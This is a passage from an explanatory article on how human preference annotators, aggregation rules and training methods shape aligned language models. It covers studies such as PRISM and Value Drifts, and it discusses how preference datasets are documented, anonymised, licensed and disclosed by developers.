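| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

These gaps range from 3.5 to 4.9 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 3.4 to 5.0), and all three were statistically significant. The models did not show similar gaps in the other quality. For example, those trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

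Black and conservative participants rated the responses higher for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. People who approve of most responses may give DPO fewer clear contrasts to learn from. Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness are closer to the judgments of White and liberal participants. In the study of demographic profiles described earlier, open models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. The result therefore doesn't show that Black users would find the model trained on White participants' ratings more emotionally aware. Testing that would require new Black and White judges to compare the two models' answers.

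### Rating scales and aggregation rules

Ali and colleagues also trained models on different versions of the toxicity ratings from all participants. The table shows how far each version lowered the toxicity score compared with the untrained models:

| Version of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, merged into three points | −0.225 |
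| Merged into two points, without neutral ratings | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22 per cent more than the two-point scale did, a difference of 0.044 on a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than majority voting did, a difference of 0.084.

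Neither comparison held the amount of data fixed. The two-point version dropped neutral ratings. It was also converted from five-point answers, so it shows what is lost by discarding detail afterwards, and people asked a yes-or-no question might have answered differently. For the aggregation rules, keeping every rating gave 5,475 toxicity ratings, while majority voting left at most one for each of the 1,761 pairs. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of pairs, so requiring unanimity left only about 260.

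The amount of data can't fully explain the differences, because averaging also left one rating per pair and did almost as well as keeping them all. Majority voting did little better than choosing a rater at random, perhaps because it often amounted to the same thing. With about three raters and five possible ratings, ties are common, and the researchers broke them randomly. The result is a good reason not to use majority voting with few raters and a long scale, but weaker evidence against using it with ten raters and two options.

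### How far the results reach

The group datasets were small. Each person rated five pairs, so the 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Because the pairs were drawn at random, the Black and White participants' datasets contained partly different responses, which may explain some of the gap between the models. Using seven starting models gives some protection against a chance result, but all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings.

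People within each group also disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, so none of these models learned a view that its whole group shared.

Two experts checked 50 of the automatic scores and agreed with 85 per cent of them on average. An error rate of 15 per cent is larger than the gaps between groups. The errors do no harm if they affect both models equally, but they could create a gap if the automatic judge scores one model's style more highly.

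The starting models also had plenty of room to become less toxic. Training them on emotional-awareness ratings alone lowered their toxicity scores by about 0.146, so much of the drop in toxicity relative to the starting models may not depend on anyone's toxicity ratings. Models that already have safety training and answer questions about work or health might change much less.

### Opinions and regions after alignment

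Earlier studies mostly compared a finished model with its predecessor, which makes it hard to know how much the annotators contributed. OpenAI's 2022 study of InstructGPT was an exception because it tested whether the model suited only the people who had trained it. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred its answers about as often as those who had. OpenAI also divided its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they were trained on. But the new contractors came from the same suppliers, so the test is weak evidence about people outside that workforce.

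In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to US opinion surveys with those of 60 demographic groups. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer than earlier models to the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans. The prompts, demonstrations and training method had changed along with the feedback, so any of these could have caused the shift.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, narrowed down the causes by testing models at successive stages of training. They used four chat models with 7 billion parameters, all now outdated, and the models they were built from. In one task, the models had to guess the secret word in transcripts of a word game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. Before post-training, accuracy was similar for all three groups. Training one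 Mistral model on demonstrations raised its accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Preference training then changed accuracy much less.

They also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. After post-training, all four chat models had moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. Human annotators cannot be the direct cause in three of the four, because GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for those models. A team that finds a regional skew should check its demonstrations and AI feedback before blaming its preference annotators.

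Ryan and colleagues found that, on Reddit questions about countries, the reward model used to train the chat model Starling rated the United States more positively on average than almost every other country. They found no sign that Starling itself had picked up this bias.

### Separating the annotators from everything else

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how models' opinions changed during each stage of training. They took 550 questions from PRISM on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. They had models answer each question five times and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

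Demonstrations had a large effect early in training. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on Alpaca, a set of model-written demonstrations, raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points and neutral ones by 1. The datasets leaned the same way, with 72.3 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's supportive.

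Training on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, usually changed the models' opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which is too strong for some of their results. Training on UltraFeedback raised supportive answers on climate change by 20 points with one method and 27 with another. The researchers also found that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets mostly took similar positions and differed in style, so annotators had little chance to express a view on the issue itself. That is a good reason for the generally small effect.

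To test this explanation, they had a model write one supportive and one opposed response to each of 9,453 prompts, then labelled every supportive response as preferred. With identical data, the change in the Llama model's support for immigration depended heavily on the method:

| Training method | Change in supportive answers |
|---|---|
| DPO | +53 points |
| SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model | +15 points |
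| PPO, a form of reinforcement learning | 0 points |

PPO produced larger changes when the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the ranking depends partly on the settings.

Ali and colleagues also found that the result depended on the training method. With the same combined ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered the toxicity score by 0.159 and GRPO, another form of reinforcement learning, lowered it by 0.020. That difference is about four times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

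Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability, as Huang and colleagues did with MultiPref, also changes the model without new annotators. On the same dataset, the version of this method in *RE-PO* (2025) raised a Llama model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 36.7 with ordinary DPO to 41.1, and a Mistral model's from 28.8 to 31.8.

A project therefore needs a different comparison for each possible cause:

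| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Who judges the responses | Prompts, responses, number of labels, training |
| Prompts | The subjects or difficulty | Annotators, the model that writes the responses, number of labels, training |
| Candidate responses | Which responses people see | Prompts, annotators, number of labels, training |
| Training method | The algorithm or its settings | All the labels |

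These causes can also interact. Tenant and landlord annotators may produce identical models if both candidate responses give the same advice in different words, but very different models if one response favours the tenant. To check, the project can train four models, one for each combination of annotator group and candidate set. If the tenant and landlord models' scores differ by 1 point with ordinary candidates and 6 points with varied ones, the choice of candidates changes the annotators' effect by 5 points. Measuring that change as precisely as a single gap takes twice as many prompts per model, because the estimate combines the errors of four scores instead of two.

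### The same questions with different votes

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) simulated votes to isolate the effect of how annotators vote. They used everyday questions with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. For each of six values, they chose a side, labelled its answer as preferred, and reversed the label on none, 25 per cent or 45 per cent of the training questions. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a Llama model, then repeated the process for the opposite side.

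The table shows how often the trained models chose the favoured side on new questions, averaged over all 12 combinations. The untrained model's average was 50 per cent by design.

| Labels for the favoured side | Strong drift penalty | Weak drift penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

With a weak penalty, a 25 per cent minority had no visible effect on the model's usual choice. The reward model had learned which side usually won and applied that preference to nearly every question.

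This is easier with a simulated minority than with real people, because the simulated votes fell on random questions. Real annotators may object consistently to one subject, which a reward model could learn as an exception. The researchers also ran each setting only once. The trained models often gave the two answer letters less than half of their probability combined, so the percentages show which answer was more likely, not how often a user would see it.

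In a further experiment, Dierking and colleagues trained models to give the answers that most members of a real group had chosen in Pew opinion surveys. One model learned the majority answers of very liberal Democrats and another those of very conservative Republicans. On 374 new political questions, the models matched their own group's majority 93 per cent of the time on average, up from 50 per cent before training.

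This effect is far larger than the gaps of under 5 points in Ali and colleagues' experiment, but much of the difference comes from the experiments' designs. The Pew experiment used only questions on which the groups took opposite sides, each by a majority of more than 65 per cent, and it replaced each group's answers with that group's majority answer. Ali and colleagues kept individual ratings from groups whose views overlapped. Before predicting the effect of changing its annotators, a project team should check how often the two groups' labels differ on its own material.

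### Testing more than the usual answer

A model can behave suitably by default and still fail users who ask for something else, so Dierking and colleagues also told their models which side to take. Before training, the Llama model could follow instructions to take either side on 88 per cent of new multiple-choice questions. After it was trained to imitate answers from only one side, it could do so on 0.9 per cent.

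The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words, so a multiple-choice test alone would have overstated it. On a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced, scores for answers requested from the opposing side fell from 6.3 to 5.1, so the answers still leaned the way the user had asked.

Briefly training the models further to recognise which answer fits which view raised the multiple-choice figure to 95 per cent. The models still chose the favoured side by default on 90 per cent of questions. Developers can therefore restore some flexibility without collecting new preferences, although the extra training used prompts worded much like those in the test.

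*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of a model's default behaviour, built from the choices of people who had not trained the models. The test contains 2,262 situations in which someone asks for advice and could take either of two actions, and it records which action ten people preferred in each. When at least eight of the ten agreed, some leading models still recommended the opposite action in 15 to 20 per cent of cases. When people were evenly divided, a model's repeated answers agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time on average.

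Taubenfeld and colleagues did not examine who supplied the models' feedback, but a project could test its matched models on the same situations. If broader recruitment helps, the model trained on the broader group should contradict a clear consensus less often. It is less clear that a model's answers should split evenly when people's do, since users may reasonably expect the same advice when they ask the same question twice.

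## Documenting and releasing the dataset

Suppose another company trains a chatbot on the housing-advice comparisons and finds that it sides with tenants. Most annotators may have been tenants, the candidate responses may have favoured tenants, or the dataset's makers may have instructed annotators to favour them. The labels could look the same in all three cases, so the company has to rely on the makers' documentation to identify the cause.

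### What a later user needs to know

The example entries are invented:

| What to record | Example | Why a later user needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To train a chatbot that gives general housing advice, but not legal representation | To judge how far a new use is from the original one |
| Annotators | 400 tenants and 200 landlords in England, from a survey panel | To see whose preferences a model will learn |
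| Pay | £14 an hour, including training and waiting | To judge whether the work was fair and whether people had reason to rush |
| Consent | The full text of the form | To know which uses people accepted |
| Instructions | Every version, with dates | To tell an opinion from a rule |
| Interface | Screenshots, and the order of responses for each comparison | To check for position bias |
| Responses | Model version, settings and date for each one | To see whether they resemble a newer model's answers |
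| Exclusions | 31 people and 2,140 comparisons, with reasons | To check whether filtering removed a minority view |
| Agreement | Raw agreement and alpha, before and after filtering | To separate real agreement from the effect of filtering |
| Aggregation | Majority of five, with individual votes in another file | To try a different rule |
| Known gaps | Nobody in social housing, English only | To avoid relying on the data there |
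| Licence | Separate terms for annotators' text and models' responses | To know what the law allows |

Makers should start documenting a dataset before they collect any data, because people forget why they made a decision. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, also advise makers to state plainly what they don't know, and suggest testing a draft with a mock interview, in which an outsider turns each heading into a question for a project member.

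### Datasheets, data statements and CrowdWorkSheets

Several research groups have published standard forms for documenting datasets. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) follows the practice in electronics of giving every component a sheet of its characteristics and test results. Data statements, introduced in 2018 for language datasets, are modelled on how medical and social researchers describe their participants. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is specifically for crowdsourced annotation.

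| | Datasheet | Data statement, version 3 | CrowdWorkSheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Questions in seven groups | 17 elements | 25 questions in five stages |
| Most detailed on | Contents, consent, distribution and upkeep | Language, and the backgrounds of writers and annotators | Annotators' work and what happens to their answers |
| Pay | How much workers received | How the makers set the rate | The amount and any pay standard considered |
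| Consent | Exact wording, and any way to revoke it | A brief description of the process | Whether annotators knew the risks and how the data would be shared |
| Instructions | No separate question | A link to the guidelines | The exact text |
| Disagreement | Errors and noise in general | A link to agreement figures | Patterns of disagreement, and how individual answers became labels |

The makers of a preference dataset could document the annotation with CrowdWorkSheets and everything else with a datasheet. These forms are meant for many kinds of data, so the makers should also record the version and settings of the model that produced each response and the order in which annotators saw the responses.

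In CrowdWorkSheets, Díaz and colleagues ask dataset makers which perspectives they wanted to favour and which they thought would be harmful to include. In their invented example, a project labels 20,000 tweets for toxicity. It recruits people who have experienced online harassment and rejects anyone who doesn't recognise several clearly toxic tweets. Both choices are defensible, but a later user who didn't know about them could mistake the labels for the general public's view.

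Forms help only if people answer them honestly. When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large US technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical ones when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the form. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. They warn that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains.

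### PRISM as a filled-in example

The PRISM dataset has a data statement and a "data clause", which sets the terms of use. The statement covers most of the items in the first table, including pay, dates, the full consent text and a long list of limitations. Kirk and colleagues adapted the data statement format to conversations with chatbots by treating the participants and the 21 models as two sets of speakers.

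They also report how they checked for AI-written text. They had asked participants not to use AI but had no technical way to stop them, so they read 100 of the texts and judged that none was AI-written. Even if their judgement was perfect, finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of AI-written texts of up to about 3 per cent.

The researchers' check for personal details was narrower. They used software to search participants' texts for phone numbers and email addresses, then read all 167 texts it flagged and found only false alarms. Such a search would miss a text in which someone names their employer or describes a dispute that colleagues would recognise.

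Even careful documentation can contain mistakes. The data statement reports that an automated filter flagged 0.06 per cent of the texts as potentially harmful, but a table in the same paper gives 634 out of 106,554, which is 0.6 per cent, ten times as many. Someone deciding whether to filter the data would want the right figure.

PRISM's data clause forbids attempts to identify participants and licenses their text separately from the models' responses. Anyone may reuse the participants' text, even commercially, if they give credit. The models' responses are for non-commercial use only, and users must also follow the terms of each model's provider. Training a reward model requires both prompts and responses, so whether a company can train one on PRISM depends on the stricter licence.

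### Why individual judgements are worth releasing

If a dataset contains only majority labels, nobody can recover the votes behind them. Díaz and colleagues ask dataset makers to consider publishing a measure of disagreement for each item.

Dataset creators can choose how much detail about annotators to release. Vote counts for each response are enough to train on soft labels. A random ID for each annotator also lets researchers estimate reliability, limit the influence of people who labelled thousands of items, and see which annotators tend to vote the same way. Adding age, gender or country lets them compare or reweight groups.

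Each addition also makes people easier to identify. A random ID hides a person's name but links everything that person wrote. PRISM's public files also contain participants' ethnicity and religion in their own words, with 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. Some of these may be unique to one person.

### How quickly people become unique

PRISM's 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, an average of 20 per country. Splitting each country by two genders and six age bands makes 12 cells:

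20 / 12 ≈ 1.7 people per cell

If people fell into these 900 cells at random, about 19 per cent would be the only person in their cell. Adding four levels of education would raise this to about 66 per cent.

The real distribution is worse for people from small groups. 630 of the participants were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, which leaves an average of about 12 for each of the other 73 countries, or about one per cell. At least six countries have a single participant, whose record can be identified from country of birth alone.

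If only one participant is a 58-year-old woman from a particular country, a colleague who knows she took part could find her record without her name and read her conversations about abortion or her marriage. For this reason, McMillan-Major and Bender recommend reporting demographics for the dataset as a whole, not for each annotator. Following that advice would have prevented PRISM from linking people's ratings to their backgrounds, which was its central purpose.

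Makers can reduce the risk, but they lose some analysis each time:

| Remedy | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser categories | Give a region instead of a country, and three age bands instead of six | Comparisons between countries or narrow age groups |
| Separate files | Publish judgements and annotators' traits with nothing to connect them | Any comparison of how different groups judged |
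| Controlled access | Researchers apply for the detailed data and promise not to identify anyone | Quick checks by outsiders, especially those without an institution behind them |

With eight regions, two genders and three age bands, there are 48 cells with an average of 31 people. Some cells would again be much smaller, since PRISM's 60 participants born in Asia would average ten per cell. Coarser categories often lose less useful information than they seem to. For example, only nine of those participants were born in India, too few to show how Indian users differ from anyone else. The loss is greater for researchers who want to combine several datasets or predict individual judgements.

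Releasing annotators' traits in separate files requires care, because the list of items someone judged can identify the same person in each file. Suppose one file gives annotators' ages, another gives their genders, and each uses new random IDs. If both files also list which items each person judged, anyone can match the lists and link each person's age to their gender. This is especially easy when annotators write their own prompts.

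Controlled access keeps the most detail, but someone has to review applications for as long as the dataset exists. The licence must also bind anyone who hosts a copy to the same restrictions. A sensible compromise is to publish the individual votes with random IDs and broad categories, and to keep exact traits and free text for approved researchers. The makers have to choose how to release the data before recruitment, so that the consent form can describe it.

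### What developers disclose

*Decoding Alignment*, a 2025 survey by Ilias Chalkidis, used ten questions to assess developers' public documentation for six model families. It graded each answer from 0 for no information to 4 for a complete account. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever provided much detail, and most of it dated from 2022 and 2023.

| Model family | Most detailed account of its human feedback | Later or missing information |
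|---|---|---|
| GPT | Annotators' demographics, screening and full guidelines in 2022 | Nothing on hiring from GPT-4 onwards |
| Claude | About 160,000 published comparisons, demographics and excerpts of the instructions in 2022 | For Claude 3 and 4, a statement that outside platforms manage the workers |
| Llama | For Llama 2, the rating scale and a total of about 1.4 million comparisons | No number of annotators or demographics |
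| Gemini | A brief description of how people compared and rated responses | No volume or filtering |
| Gemma | A statement that human raters supplied pairs of preferences | Nothing on six of the ten questions |
| Qwen | A statement that annotators ranked responses | Nothing on who they were or how many comparisons they made |

Google may have regarded its Gemini documents as covering Gemma too. The grades are one person's judgement, and the survey left out Mistral, DeepSeek and OLMo, a model family known for its openness. The decline is still clear from the documents themselves. The latest reports that Chalkidis read from OpenAI and Anthropic, for GPT-5 and Claude 4, didn't explain whether or how the companies used human preference data in training.

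In 2026 Lambert wrote that no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The projects described earlier allow a partial test:

| Project | Model weights available | Human preferences available | Collection methods published |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | No | No | Mostly |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | No | Yes | Partly |
| Llama 2 | Yes | No | Partly |
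| PRISM | Trained no model | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAssistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HelpSteer3 | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

OpenAssistant appears to be a counterexample to Lambert's statement, although its models date from 2023 and its volunteers ranked replies written by people. HelpSteer3 is nearly a counterexample too, and Lambert names the HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of this kind. But NVIDIA started from Llama 3.3, which Meta had already trained on unpublished preference data, so outsiders can examine only the last set of human judgements that shaped the final model. Lambert's statement is therefore too strong if it covers every open model ever released. It does fit Llama, Gemma and Qwen, whose developers had published no preference data when Chalkidis surveyed them.

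### Why developers withhold it

Developers rarely explain why they disclose so little about their datasets. OpenAI did in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for not describing how it built its dataset. Chalkidis also suspects commercial secrecy, but he thinks other causes matter more. He infers that companies now write mainly about reasoning and new abilities, may have little new to report about human feedback, and rely more on AI-generated data.

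Contracts can also prevent release. According to Lambert, data companies' default terms often forbid customers from publishing the data they buy, sometimes in the fine print. A developer that wants an open dataset has to negotiate the right to publish before work begins. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that documenting a dataset in a datasheet takes time and could expose a company to legal claims or reveal trade secrets.

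These reasons for withholding information are much stronger for some facts than for others. A rival could train on published comparisons, but it would gain little from learning that annotators earned £14 an hour. Privacy is a good reason to withhold an individual's traits, but a weak reason to withhold the number of participants and their countries.

### The European training-data summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

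The summary must cover all stages of training, including alignment, so it must also cover human feedback. But the template groups content by source, such as public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users and synthetic data, and has no separate heading for human feedback. Developers must disclose whether they trained on users' interactions with their models. They can describe a private preference dataset in general terms, without disclosing how many annotators worked on it, their countries, their pay, the instructions they received, whether they consented or how much they agreed with each other.

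These gaps reflect the summary's purpose, which is largely to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest use their legal rights. The Act separately requires many developers to keep technical documentation on how they obtained and selected their data. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, but the public can't.

### Corrections and withdrawals

A dataset needs a named contact, version numbers and a public list of known errors. PRISM has a way to report problems, but under its data clause the dataset won't be updated after the first release. This lets researchers repeat an analysis on the same data, but leaves no obvious way to correct the figure for harmful texts in the dataset's documentation.

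The promise also conflicts with the clause's offer to remove people's data, which the makers can't honour without changing the dataset. The offer is more generous than PRISM's consent form, which gave participants 14 days to withdraw. Under the clause, participants can ask for removal at any time, and the makers promise to deal with requests within 30 days of confirming the person's identity.

Researchers want old versions of a dataset to stay online so that they can reproduce results, but those versions would still contain withdrawn records. The dataset's makers can take the old files down and publish the number of removed records and how much the main results changed. They can also list the random IDs of removed records so that people with copies know what to delete. McMillan-Major and Bender suggest a licence that forbids others to host copies unless they have a process for keeping those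 copies up to date.

### Ageing responses

PRISM's statement lists newer models that its participants never saw, including Claude 3 and Llama 3, both released within months of the data collection. Comparisons between responses from old models become less useful as models improve, but the participants' prompts and descriptions of what they want from a chatbot should stay useful for longer.

Labels can also become outdated as the world changes. Díaz and colleagues give the examples of new slang and revised legal or medical standards. If tenancy law changed, the answer labelled as preferred for the landlord question could become wrong. The makers could have new annotators judge a few hundred of the old pairs each year, then correct or retire the data on subjects where the verdicts have changed.

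### Uses the annotators did not agree to

Once a dataset is public, its labels can be used to train models the annotators have never heard of. *Decoding Alignment* reports that Meta trained Llama 2's reward models partly on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, so judgements by Anthropic's crowdworkers helped shape a competitor's product. A developer can also swap the preferred and rejected responses in a harmlessness dataset and use it to train a harmful model.

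PRISM is an example of a milder mismatch. Its consent form stated that the researchers would use the data for research and release it publicly "for future research". The data clause also allows people to use the data to develop AI systems, and the licence on participants' own text permits commercial use. Some participants may have expected these uses, but the form didn't make them clear.

Dataset makers can keep the licence consistent with the annotators' consent by copying the permitted uses from the consent form word for word. If someone later proposes a different use, the makers should ask the annotators again or refuse. To ask again, they need a way to reach the annotators, and any contact details they keep must be protected. A recruitment platform may be able to pass on the question without giving the makers anyone's name.
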